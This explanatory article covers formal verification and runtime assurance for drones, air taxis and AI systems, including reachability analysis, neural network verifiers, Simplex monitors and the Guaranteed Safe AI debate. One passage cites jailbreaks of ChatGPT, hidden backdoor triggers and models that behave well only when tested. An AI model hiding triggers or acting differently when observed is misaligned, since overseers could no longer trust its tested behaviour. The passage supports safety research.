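Test flights can only sample the gusts and sensor errors a drone will meet, because even a narrow range of conditions contains infinitely many combinations. A proof can cover all of these combinations, so it can support a worst-case certificate.

Engineers have to supply a model of the system and its surroundings, a set of permitted disturbances and sensor errors, and the property they want to prove. For the drone, the model consists of the equations that turn acceleration into speed and speed into distance. The permitted set contains every accelerometer error up to 0.02 m/s² and every tracking error up to 8 m. The property is that the drone stays within 50 m of its centre line for 60 seconds without satellites. The proof shows only that the property holds if the drone behaves like the model and every error stays inside the set.

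### Following every flight at once

A simulation follows one flight, whereas reachability analysis follows a set that contains every flight the model allows. The engineer begins with all the states (positions, speeds and so on) in which the system might start. Software computes a set containing every state the system could reach during one short time step, under any permitted disturbance. That set becomes the starting point for the next step, and the software repeats this until it has covered the whole duration. It then checks whether any of the sets touches the unsafe region. Song and colleagues, in their analysis of a quadrotor with an L1 controller, write the check as

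Reach(X₀, t) ∩ U = ∅

where X₀ contains the starting states, t is the duration, U contains the unsafe states and ∅ means that the two sets have nothing in common. They made the quadrotor's uncertain mass an extra state variable, so one calculation covered every mass in the permitted range.

Software can rarely compute the reachable set exactly, so it computes a larger set of a simpler shape, such as a box, that is guaranteed to contain the true one. This over-approximation is safe because if the larger set misses the unsafe region, so does the true set. But if the larger set touches the unsafe region, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states that the system can never reach.

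The drone shows how this happens. Its velocity error grows by at most 0.02 m/s every second. Suppose a crude tool takes 20-second steps and assumes that the velocity error has its largest value throughout each step. That value is 0.4 m/s in the first step, which allows 8 m of drift, then 0.8 m/s (16 m) and 1.2 m/s (24 m). The total is 48 m. Shorter steps waste less:

| Step length | Bound on drift after 60 s | With 8 m of tracking error | Proves the 50 m limit? |
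| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 s | 48 m | 56 m | No |
| 5 s | 39 m | 47 m | Yes |
| 1 s | 36.6 m | 44.6 m | Yes |
| Exact calculation | 36 m | 44 m | Yes |

Every row describes the same drone, which meets the requirement. An authority that received only the first calculation would still have to refuse it a certificate.

### Sixty seconds without satellites

The exact calculation uses the drift formula ½bt², where b is the accelerometer error. An error that varies between −b and b can't do worse than a constant one, so after 60 seconds the drift is at most

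½ × 0.02 × 60² = 36 m

Adding the 8 m of tracking error gives 44 m, which is within the 50 m limit. The guarantee holds until the drift reaches 42 m, at t = √(2 × 42 / 0.02) ≈ 64.8 seconds.

The result depends mostly on the accelerometer. If its error is twice as large, the drift after 60 seconds is 72 m, the total is 80 m, and the guarantee expires after 45.8 seconds.

The calculation also assumes that the drone knows its exact velocity when it loses the signal. An initial velocity error of 0.1 m/s adds 6 m over the minute, which uses up the entire margin. An error in the estimated tilt matters even more, because an accelerometer also senses gravity. If the tilt estimate is off by 0.12 degrees, part of gravity registers as a sideways acceleration of 0.02 m/s². If an operator took the 0.02 limit from the accelerometer's data sheet without accounting for tilt, the actual error could be twice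 that limit.

With the proof, the operator has to show that accelerometers stay within the limit when they are hot, cold, vibrating or old, instead of flying 2,995 outages. That is usually easier, because a technician can test a sensor on a bench. The proof also gives the authority a way to set p when the limit isn't certain. If the property holds whenever all the assumptions hold, the drone's failure probability can't exceed the probability that at least one assumption fails.

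### Proofs without an expiry date

Reachability analysis covers a fixed duration, but a barrier function can show that a system stays safe indefinitely. The function assigns a number B to every state. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) gives three conditions: B must be zero or more in every starting state, it must be negative in every unsafe state, and wherever B is zero or more, the system's motion must not carry it below zero.

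For a drone flying towards a wall, B could be the distance to the wall minus the braking distance, x − v²/(2a), where x is the distance to the wall, v is the speed and a is the deceleration. If the drone brakes fully whenever B reaches zero, the distance to the wall and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, so B never becomes negative and the drone never hits the wall. The drone without satellite positioning eventually drifts out of any corridor, so no such function exists for it unless the function also depends on time.

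Finding a barrier function for a complicated system by hand is very hard, so researchers train neural networks to act as one. They must then verify that the network meets the conditions everywhere. Henzinger and colleagues explain that if this is done with a simple grid, the number of points to check grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, and the 18 variables of Song and colleagues' quadrotor need 10³⁶. Henzinger and colleagues therefore propose checking the network during operation, and only in the region the system is about to enter.

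### Neural networks, one neuron at a time

Many neural networks use a unit called a ReLU, which passes on its input if it is positive (on) and outputs zero if it isn't (off). For any fixed choice of which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula, and a constraint solver can search for an input that breaks the property. If the solver finds none in any of the on-off cases, it has proved the property. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, so the solver has to avoid going through them one by one.

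The best-known early success was the verification of networks from ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. Its developers had replaced a very large table of manoeuvres with 45 small networks of 300 ReLUs each. In 2017, a team led by Guy Katz built a solver called Reluplex that splits a neuron into its two cases only when it has to. Reluplex proved several properties of these networks and found inputs that violated others. ACAS Xu suits this kind of proof because each network takes only five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. Engineers can describe a class of encounters as ranges of those numbers and prove a property for every encounter in that class.

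Newer tools rely on bound propagation, which pushes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer. A network with two ReLUs is enough to show how it works:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

This is the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1. Suppose a verifier has to prove that y stays below 1.5. Each ReLU can output up to 1, so adding their ranges gives an upper bound of 2, and the proof fails. Adding the ranges doesn't account for the fact that the two neurons can't both be on. A method called branch and bound fixes this by splitting the problem at x = 0. One neuron is off in each half, so the verifier gets a bound of 1 in both.

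A better bound can make the split unnecessary. On this range, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels and the sum is exactly 1.

α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the latest annual verification competition, combines linear bounds of this kind with branch and bound and runs them on graphics processors. Eleven teams entered that competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). ACAS Xu is still among the 2026 benchmarks, as are a vision transformer and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. A benchmark's inclusion doesn't mean that any tool proved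 its property, since a tool that runs out of time scores zero. The driving model Alpamayo R1, with 10 billion parameters, is about 70 times as large as VGG-16.

For image classifiers, the claims are also much narrower than for ACAS Xu. Ladner and colleagues describe a typical task as showing that a classifier's answer stays the same for every image within a small distance of one particular image. A benchmark might contain 100 such particular images. A car's camera takes that many in a few seconds, and nobody has the camera's images before the drive.

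The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so a tool that guesses needs to be right about 94 percent of the time to break even. But the organisers generally don't know the true answers, so when two tools disagree, they accept a claimed violation only if the tool supplies an input that breaks the property. If no tool finds such an input, a faulty proof can go unnoticed. A certifier would therefore want a second tool, or a proof that a small independent program can check.

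Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers treat the network as if it computed with exact numbers, but real hardware rounds them. Ladner and colleagues checked violations with a fixed software version and processor, but they concede that details of execution can still turn a violation into a pass when an input is very close to the limit. An aircraft's chip may round differently from the computer that ran the proof, so the property needs a margin larger than the rounding error.

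### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works on networks that are too large for these tools, because it uses only their outputs. The software adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to that most common answer, not to the original network's output.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each input value. Suppose the most common answer has probability at least p_A, and every other answer has probability at most p_B. The vote can't change as long as the input moves by less than

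R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The distance is the square root of the summed squared changes to all input values. Moving the input by a distance r also moves the cloud of noisy copies. Because the old and new clouds overlap, p_A can fall only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and p_B can rise only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ), even for the least favourable network. These two limits become equal at r = R.

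The radius is 0.58 for an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 when σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01. Because the software estimates these probabilities by sampling, the guarantee comes with a confidence level. If the classifier gives the same answer for all of 1,000 noisy copies, the engineer can claim at 95 percent confidence only that p_A is at least 0.997, which limits the radius to about 2.75σ.

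An agent acts on a sequence of inputs, and an attacker can choose each change after seeing how the agent reacted to the last. Researchers have extended smoothing to this case by adding noise to every observation and making a claim about the whole run. If the agent completes its task with probability p under noise alone, then it still does so with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where B is the combined size of all the changes, again the square root of the summed squares.

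Suppose the drone receives ten position readings a second, with σ = 2 m of added noise, and stays in its corridor in 99.9 percent of one-minute flights. A single reading that is 3 m off lowers the guarantee to 94 percent. An offset of half a metre in all 600 readings gives B = 12.2 m and lowers the guarantee to about 0.1 percent. The drone would probably cope easily with a half-metre offset, but this theorem can't show it. The method therefore suits brief glitches far better than the steady errors that a degraded sensor tends to produce.

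### Fog and the trouble with pixels

Bound propagation and smoothing both usually model a degraded image as one within a small distance of a clean one. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Brightening every value by one grey level out of 255 makes no visible difference, but it moves the image by √150,528/255, or about 1.5. That is more than twice the radius of 0.58.

Enlarging the radius to cover fog doesn't help, because it would then also cover images with a pedestrian removed. Fog that shifts a typical value by a fifth of its range moves the image by about 78, while painting over a pedestrian who occupies 20 by 50 pixels changes only 3,000 values and moves the image by at most 55. A network that gives the same answer for every image within the larger radius therefore can't be detecting pedestrians.

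Fog changes many pixels, but it changes them together. If the distance d to the object in each pixel is known, a simple model of fog replaces the pixel's brightness I with

I·e^(−βd) + A·(1 − e^(−βd))

where A is the brightness of the fog and β its thickness. A verifier can then check every β from 0 to 0.03 per metre, which is a range of one number instead of 150,528. The proof is only as good as the formula, which assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere.

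Glare depends on the lens, the dirt on it and the angle of the sun, and no short formula describes it well. Engineers can instead train a generative network to produce realistic images from a few numbers, such as a vehicle's position and heading and some variables for lighting. They connect its output to the controller's input, so the verifier only has to search through those few numbers. Sydney Katz and colleagues at Stanford used this method on a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, and proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for every image their generator can produce. The proof doesn't cover conditions the generator never produces, which could include low sun on wet tarmac, so they also needed to measure how much of the real variety the generator captured.

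A perception contract specifies how large the perception software's error may be under given conditions. For example, it may require the software to locate a landing pad to within 2 m when visibility exceeds 500 m. Engineers then prove, without modelling the image, that the controller is safe for every error the contract allows, and separately gather evidence that the software meets the contract. For a learned component, this evidence usually comes from tests, so the combined safety claim is probabilistic even though the controller's part is proved.

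Engineers can derive the detection limits of a simple enough algorithm from geometry. Bansal, Zhao and colleagues (2023) do this in *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* for an air taxi that uses lidar to look for obstacles below it. They consider neural networks unverifiable, so their safety argument relies instead on a classical algorithm that looks for breaks in the shape of the ground. The algorithm always detects a flat-sided obstacle if two neighbouring laser points hit it. With points one degree apart, this guarantees detection of a one-metre obstacle out to 28.6 m.

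Bansal and colleagues then calculate the fastest speed from which the air taxi can still stop within the detection range. With a deceleration of 4 m/s² and a computing delay of 0.25 seconds, that is about 14 m/s. The calculation represents bad weather as a shorter effective range. If fog reduces the range to 15 m, the air taxi has to slow down to 10 m/s. Effective range is a far more useful way to describe fog than a distance between images, but someone still has to measure how much a given fog reduces it. The guarantee also excludes surfaces that are transparent or absorb nearly all the laser light.

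### When no controller can succeed

A proof can also show that no controller will work. Suppose the drone's accelerometer gives exactly the same readings on two flights, but they are 0.02 m/s² too high on one and 0.02 m/s² too low on the other, with slightly different winds accounting for the difference in true acceleration. As with the position sensor that was 30 m off, the controller gives the same commands on both flights because the readings are the same. After 60 seconds, the two aircraft are ½ × 0.04 × 60² = 72 m apart, so at least one must be 36 m or more from the centre line.

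Therefore, no software can guarantee a 30 m corridor with these sensors. By the same argument, no guarantee for the 50 m corridor can last longer than 70.7 seconds. The existing proof covers 64.8 seconds, so perfect tracking would add less than six. An operator who needs a two-minute guarantee must use an accelerometer about three times as accurate or add another sensor.

Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues at Princeton have used information theory to generalise this idea to noisy sensors. They measure how much information a sensor provides about what matters for the task, and use this to derive an upper limit on the expected performance of any policy (a rule for choosing actions from readings). In the simplest case, an obstacle is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a camera in fog reports the correct side 70 percent of the time. A robot that has to choose a side after one such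 report can't avoid the obstacle more than 70 percent of the time.

If an authority requires 99 percent, it can reject the application without testing any software. Engineers can also use the limit to check their model. If a robot in this fog avoids 80 percent of obstacles over a long series of tests, its camera must be providing more information than the engineers assumed.

### Guaranteed safe AI

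*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof to AI systems in general, including ones far more capable than a drone's autopilot. The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

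The specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model has to include every future effect relevant to the specification, over-approximated where feasible. The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, an upper bound on the probability that it does, or an estimate of such a bound that converges on the right answer with enough computing time.

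Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't guarantee that a system is robust. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its precautions within a day of release. An attacker could also hide a trigger in a model that is cryptographically hard to find, and a system that recognises when it is being tested might behave well only then. Above some level of risk, Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to bear the burden of showing that a system is safe.

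They compare this with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison is fair, but bridge engineers could check their theory against many bridges, including those that collapsed, whereas a world model for a powerful AI system may have to be right the first time.

In a related objection, Andrew Dickson argues in his essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that any guarantee will concern a simplified and uncertain representation of the world, not the world itself. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose verified software was guaranteed against certain bugs but had no guarantee about the physical landing. He adds that a proof about the real world needs detailed data about its starting conditions.

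*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to him by a co-author of the proposal, accepts that every guarantee is about a model but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. If the model's predictions cover everything the real system could do, a guarantee about the model also holds for the system. Incomplete starting data only enlarge the set of predicted outcomes. The post also points out that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are written down.

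The drone's proof partly supports this reply, because it requires only a limit on the accelerometer error, not the exact error. But that limit is still a claim about hardware, and the proof can't supply the evidence for it. The same post praises a table-tennis robot whose designers modelled the soft rubber of its bat with three extra springs, but says this approximation has no certified error bound. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, which is a much lower standard than a safety guarantee.

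A harder problem is that a safe over-approximation may be too large to be useful. If a driverless car's model assumes only that a pedestrian can move at up to 3 m/s in any direction, then in three seconds the pedestrian could be anywhere within 9 m. A car that had to avoid that whole circle couldn't drive down an ordinary street. To let the car drive there, the model has to assume that people won't jump in front of cars, and that assumption is occasionally false.

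A commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible", and adds that nobody who believed in the guarantee would need to monitor the system in operation. The second point seems wrong, because the guarantee is conditional and a monitor can check its conditions. Another comment on the post raises the difficulty of over-approximating human psychology, which the proposal would need to do for an AI system that might manipulate people. Accelerometers and motors have data sheets and test benches, but nothing comparable exists for how a clever argument can affect a person.

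Two of Dickson's other criticisms are weaker. He suggests that most advocates promise failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can include probabilities of harm, as the 2024 paper makes clear. Dickson also expects guarantees to cover only short periods. The co-author replies in the post that a short guarantee is still useful if the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it is verified again. A guarantee of 64.8 seconds is useful for a drone that can land, but a short guarantee covers very little for an AI system whose advice takes years to take effect.

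The co-author also expects developers to reuse one world model for many AI systems, which would spread its cost. But Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* (2026) warns that a flaw in a learned world model can reach every certification based on it without anyone noticing. The proposal's supporters want models that people can read and audit, which should make such flaws easier to find, but an auditor can easily overlook what a model leaves out.

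### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

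The plan has changed a good deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Commercial models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without ARIA's money. Ammann, the new director, published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It moves the £18 million intended for that work into software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. She also thinks a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely.

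The programme's applications now start with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical uses, where software controls physical processes. Projects from the first round continue to their scheduled end. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists rolling funding for cybersecurity. It also lists the theory projects still active, including one on the formal certification of AI agents led by Alessandro Abate at Oxford.

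Cybersecurity is a sensible place to begin because a proof about software needs a much smaller model of the world. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components withstood hired attackers' attempts to break into real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. Those proofs covered the helicopter's software, not its flight through bad weather. Dickson drew the same distinction with the Mars lander.

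Ammann still hopes to reach physical systems as the tools mature, and is considering another call for applications in 2027. But the programme is due to finish at the end of that year, which leaves little time to show that anyone can build and validate a world model for a machine operating in fog, dust or glare.

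## What do runtime monitors and fallbacks add?

The proof guarantees that the drone will stay in its corridor for 64.8 seconds without satellites if its accelerometer and tracking errors stay within their limits. The guarantee doesn't cover a longer outage or an error that exceeds its limit in flight. A runtime monitor can check for both, and a fallback gives the drone something safer to do when the monitor raises an alarm.

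*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes this arrangement as a filter between the controller and the motors. The filter passes safe commands through unchanged and alters or replaces unsafe ones.

### A simple controller in reserve

In the Simplex architecture, a main controller flies the aircraft nearly all the time. It can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify. A backup controller does one job, such as landing or stopping, and is simple enough to verify. A monitor tracks the aircraft's state, and a switch hands control to the backup when the main controller is about to cause a safety violation.

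The switch has to act while recovery is still possible. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it would need over 140 m to stop, so no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to keep the car in states from which the backup can still avoid a collision.

Engineers can calculate those states beforehand, which leaves the monitor with little to compute in flight but is often too hard for complicated systems. Alternatively, the monitor can repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre from the present state and switch to it when it is about to stop working. This works for more complicated systems, but the prediction is less accurate for longer manoeuvres.

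Runtime monitors and fallbacks appeal to manufacturers mainly because the switch and the backup don't get harder to verify as the main controller gets more complex. Engineers also don't have to verify them again each time they retrain the main controller.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) drops the requirement to verify the backup in advance. Instead, the backup proposes a complete path to a safe end state, and the monitor checks that path before the aircraft commits to the main controller's next command. If the check fails, the aircraft follows the last path that passed. In one of the paper's case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The safety argument then depends almost entirely on the monitor and its model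 of the aircraft.

### When the drone has to start landing

The drone's emergency landing takes 15 seconds and has to finish before the guarantee expires at 64.8 seconds, so it has to begin by 49.8 seconds.

A real monitor checks at intervals, and each check takes time to compute. Henzinger and colleagues calculate how far ahead each check must cover. If the fallback needs h seconds, checks are ε seconds apart, and each result arrives within ε seconds, then up to 2ε seconds can go by after a check passes before the next result arrives. The fallback then needs another h seconds, so each check must cover the next h + 2ε seconds.

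With one check a second, the drone has to look 17 seconds ahead. The check at 47 seconds passes because 47 + 17 = 64, which is below 64.8. The check at 48 seconds fails because 48 + 17 = 65, which is above 64.8. Its result arrives by 49 seconds, and the drone starts to land. If it checked only every five seconds, it would have to start landing by 45 seconds.

So every outage longer than 49 seconds ends in a landing, including one that would have ended at 60 seconds with the drone still inside its corridor. The operator has to accept these landings because the drone can't predict how long an outage will last. If the drone takes five seconds to detect the loss, it has to start landing 44 seconds after detecting it.

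The drone can gain a little time by measuring conditions instead of assuming the worst. If the wind is light enough to keep the tracking error within 3 m instead of 8 m, the guarantee lasts 68.6 seconds, which is 3.8 seconds longer. The gain is small because by then the drift is growing by more than a metre every second. The extra time is lost if the wind picks up during the landing.

Engineers also have to decide what happens if the satellite signal returns halfway through a landing. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish an "unlatched" switch, which returns control as soon as the alarm condition clears, from a "latched" one, which waits for a separate release condition. With an unlatched switch and an intermittent signal, a drone could alternate between landing and climbing until its battery ran out. It might also abandon a landing because a jammer had sent it a false position. A latched switch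 that returns control only after, say, ten seconds of satellite readings consistent with the accelerometer seems better, though it would cause some more unnecessary landings.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A Simplex switch acts abruptly, which can wear out motors and alarm passengers. A safety filter that uses a control barrier function instead makes the smallest correction that keeps the system safe.

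Let x be the drone's distance to the right of its centre line and u the sideways speed the planner asks for, so that x′ = u. The distance left to the right-hand edge of the corridor is B = 50 − x. The filter lets B shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it:

B′ ≥ −kB

Since B′ = −u, this gives a speed limit:

u ≤ k(50 − x)

If k is 0.5 per second, a drone 40 m from the centre line may move outwards at up to 5 m/s. At 48 m the limit is 1 m/s, and at 50 m it is zero. The filter leaves slower commands unchanged and reduces faster ones to the limit. With several limits and several motors, the software solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the permitted command closest to the one requested.

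Wind makes the condition stricter. If gusts can push the drone outwards at up to W metres per second, the limit becomes u ≤ k(50 − x) − W, so at the edge the drone must fly inwards at W or faster. If it can't fly that fast, no command satisfies the condition and the guarantee fails.

The drone also doesn't know x exactly. Suppose its reading y is wrong by at most ε metres. The command has to be safe for every position consistent with that reading, so in still air the limit becomes

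u ≤ k(50 − y − ε)

A drone that reads 38 m, with an error of up to 10 m, may move outwards at only 1 m/s, compared with 6 m/s if the reading were exact. In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) develop this idea for more general systems and test it on a simulated Segway. They also use it to calculate how much error a learned perception system can have before the guarantee fails.

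The guarantee depends on the sensor error never exceeding ε. If the designers set ε to 10 m but the sensor reads 30 m too far to the left, the filter stops the drone at a reading of 40 m, when the drone is actually at 70 m, 20 m outside its corridor.

### Noticing that a sensor has gone wrong

The monitor therefore has to detect when an input has become worse than its stated limits. The simplest checks test whether a component is still sending data and whether its values are plausible. They detect a dead sensor, but not one that sends wrong but plausible values.

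A cross-check compares two sources, such as the accelerometer's and the satellites' estimates of how far the drone has moved. Over 20 seconds, an accelerometer within its limit can make these estimates differ by at most 4 m (ignoring the satellites' own normal error). A larger difference proves, without any statistics, that one of the two sources is outside its limit. But agreement doesn't prove that both are right. An attacker who shifts the satellite position by 4 m every 20 seconds never triggers the alarm, and moves the drone 42 m off its route in three and a half minutes. Another 8 m of tracking error puts it at the edge of the corridor.

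Cross-checks also assume that the two sources don't fail together. Zollicoffer and colleagues chose not to rely on redundant sensors because the same unfamiliar noise would affect all of them. Fog, for example, would degrade two identical cameras in the same way, so their outputs would still match and the check would miss the problem.

Out-of-distribution detection measures how much an input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. Zollicoffer and colleagues use a world model's "surprise", the gap between what it predicted and what it inferred after seeing the observation, and show that it grows with noise. For an agent with only one sensor, they use a related score based on how badly the model reconstructs the observation. If the score is too high, the agent ignores the observation and acts on the model's prediction. Like a drone navigating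 without satellites, the agent can only do this safely for a limited time.

Engineers can set a monitor's alarm threshold using only conditions they already have data on, so it isn't guaranteed to work in new ones. A monitor that detects unusual inputs can also flag harmless ones and miss harmful ones that look normal. For example, a truck painted like the sky could set off the alarm in perfect visibility, while a delayed image can mislead a planner even though it looks exactly like a current one.

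Certifiers need to know what share of bad inputs any such detector misses and what share of good inputs trigger a false alarm. Zollicoffer and colleagues report average rewards, from which neither rate can be calculated. Priyadershi and Frtunikj report both rates in their test of a driving model. Under the heaviest noise, their alarm missed 37 percent of large path deviations and had a false alarm rate of 27 percent, even though it had clean images for comparison.

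### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past measurements to set a limit that the next measurement will stay within with at least a stated probability, without assuming any particular distribution. For example, an operator might record the largest position error on each of 99 flights and find that the 95th smallest is 6 m. If the next flight comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is 6 m or less is at least 95 percent. With n past flights and a permitted failure probability α, the limit is the error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

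The argument holds only if the new flight is interchangeable with the old ones, which it is not when conditions change. If the 99 flights took place in clear weather and the next is in freezing rain, the 6 m limit is not guaranteed.

Even in familiar conditions, the 95 percent is an average. Suppose nine flights in ten are calm and the rest are gusty. The limit could hold on 99 percent of calm flights but only 59 percent of gusty ones, and the overall figure would still be 95 percent. A certificate for gusts would need a separate set of gusty flights.

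Engineers can use the same method to set an alarm's threshold. They score each normal flight by how unusual its data are and choose the threshold so that at most 5 percent of normal flights exceed it. This controls false alarms but not misses, because normal flights contain no information about how jammed or foggy flights would score. Limiting false alarms to one flight in 1,000 takes at least 999 normal flights.

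The score has to cover a whole flight rather than a single check. If the operator allows one false alarm in 1,000 checks and the drone checks once a second, about 45 percent of ten-minute flights will have at least one false alarm, assuming the checks are independent.

Some variants adjust the threshold as errors appear, and can keep the long-run error rate close to the target even when conditions change. But this requires the true answer soon after each prediction. A drone without satellite positioning can't measure its own position error, so it can't adjust the threshold this way.

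### What a missed outage costs

Let r be the share of flights with an outage, m the share of outages the monitor misses, b the chance of leaving the corridor when it misses one, and f the chance that the fallback itself causes harm. If every detected outage leads to a landing, the risk per flight is

r × [m × b + (1 − m) × f]

Suppose one flight in 500 has an outage, half of missed outages end in a breach, and 1 percent of emergency landings do harm.

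| | Outages missed | Breaches and harmful landings per 100,000 flights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | 100% | 100 |
| Working monitor | 5% | 6.9 |
| Monitor partly blinded by jamming | 50% | 51 |
| Perfect monitor | 0% | 2 |

The monitor cuts the risk by more than 90 percent if it misses only 5 percent of outages. But if the jamming that causes the outages also impairs the monitor, so that it misses half of them, the risk falls by only about half. The miss rate measured on a test range, where the operator switches the receiver off, may be a poor estimate of the rate under a jammer that supplies a false position.

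Adding a second monitor helps less when some outages blind both. Two independent monitors that each miss 5 percent of outages would both miss only 0.25 percent. But if one outage in 50 blinds both, they both miss at least 2 percent, and making either monitor more accurate in ordinary outages barely lowers that rate.

The table also leaves out false alarms. If the monitor orders a needless landing on 1 percent of ordinary flights and 1 percent of landings do harm, that adds about 10 harmful landings per 100,000 flights, more than the 6.9 from real outages. A more sensitive monitor can therefore make the drone more dangerous. If engineers reduce the miss rate from 5 to 1 percent but false alarms rise from one ordinary flight in 1,000 to one in 100, the total risk rises from 7.9 to 13 per 100,000 flights.

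### The F-16 that pulled itself up

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The US Air Force had begun fitting the system less than two years earlier.

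Auto GCAS works like a Simplex switch with a human as the main controller. It repeatedly predicts the path of its recovery manoeuvre and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain, adding a safety margin. The system takes over when the path is about to touch the ground. The F-16 version has only one manoeuvre, which makes it easy to verify and for pilots to trust.

Hobbs and colleagues list the requirements for a ground collision avoidance system in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. This order was critical to getting pilots to accept the system. One pilot said in a study that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. In 1995, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable, to find out when a recovery would feel justified. The designers then decided that a recovery doesn't count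 as a nuisance if the system starts it less than 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would scrape the ground.

The rescue shows that a monitor and fallback can work in service, but Auto GCAS has advantages that most autonomous agents lack. The ground doesn't move, the air force has mapped it, and climbing is almost always safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the system's reliability as 98 percent, which is very useful in a backup that acts only after a pilot has failed but would be much too low for a system that replaces the pilot.

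The system also stays inactive when a subsystem it depends on has failed. This is sensible, because with a faulty navigation unit it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. But the protection can therefore disappear in degraded conditions, when an aircraft may need it most. The F-16 still has a pilot at that point, whereas a drone would need another fallback that doesn't use the failed part.

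### An air taxi and a delivery van

Bansal and colleagues apply Simplex to perception as well as control. Their air taxi's safety layer compares the obstacles its lidar algorithm finds with those the neural network reports. If the network has missed one in the landing path, the air taxi stops and hovers.

How fast an air taxi can safely descend depends on how hard it can brake. In the worst case, with strong wind, a full load and two failed engines, it can brake at 1.34 m/s². Bansal and colleagues instead let an adaptive controller estimate the available braking during the descent, and it averaged 4.25 m/s². In simulation, this cut the time to land from 100 m by 34 percent, and the air taxi didn't collide in any of the scenarios they ran.

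Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the faster method leaves a gap. With the earlier figures, an air taxi descending at 14 m/s can stop within its guaranteed detection range of 28.6 m by braking at 4 m/s². If its braking suddenly drops to 1.34 m/s², it needs about 77 m to stop, and the guarantee doesn't hold for the roughly four seconds it takes to slow to a safe speed. They argue that a collision would also require an obstacle to appear during those seconds, which is reasonable but makes the claim probabilistic.

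The simulation also had no neural network. Bansal and colleagues treated every obstacle the safety layer found as one the network had missed. So the tests show that the air taxi stops in time, but not how often the two layers would disagree in ordinary use. If the obstacle stays in the way, the air taxi hovers until a person helps, which it can do only while its battery lasts.

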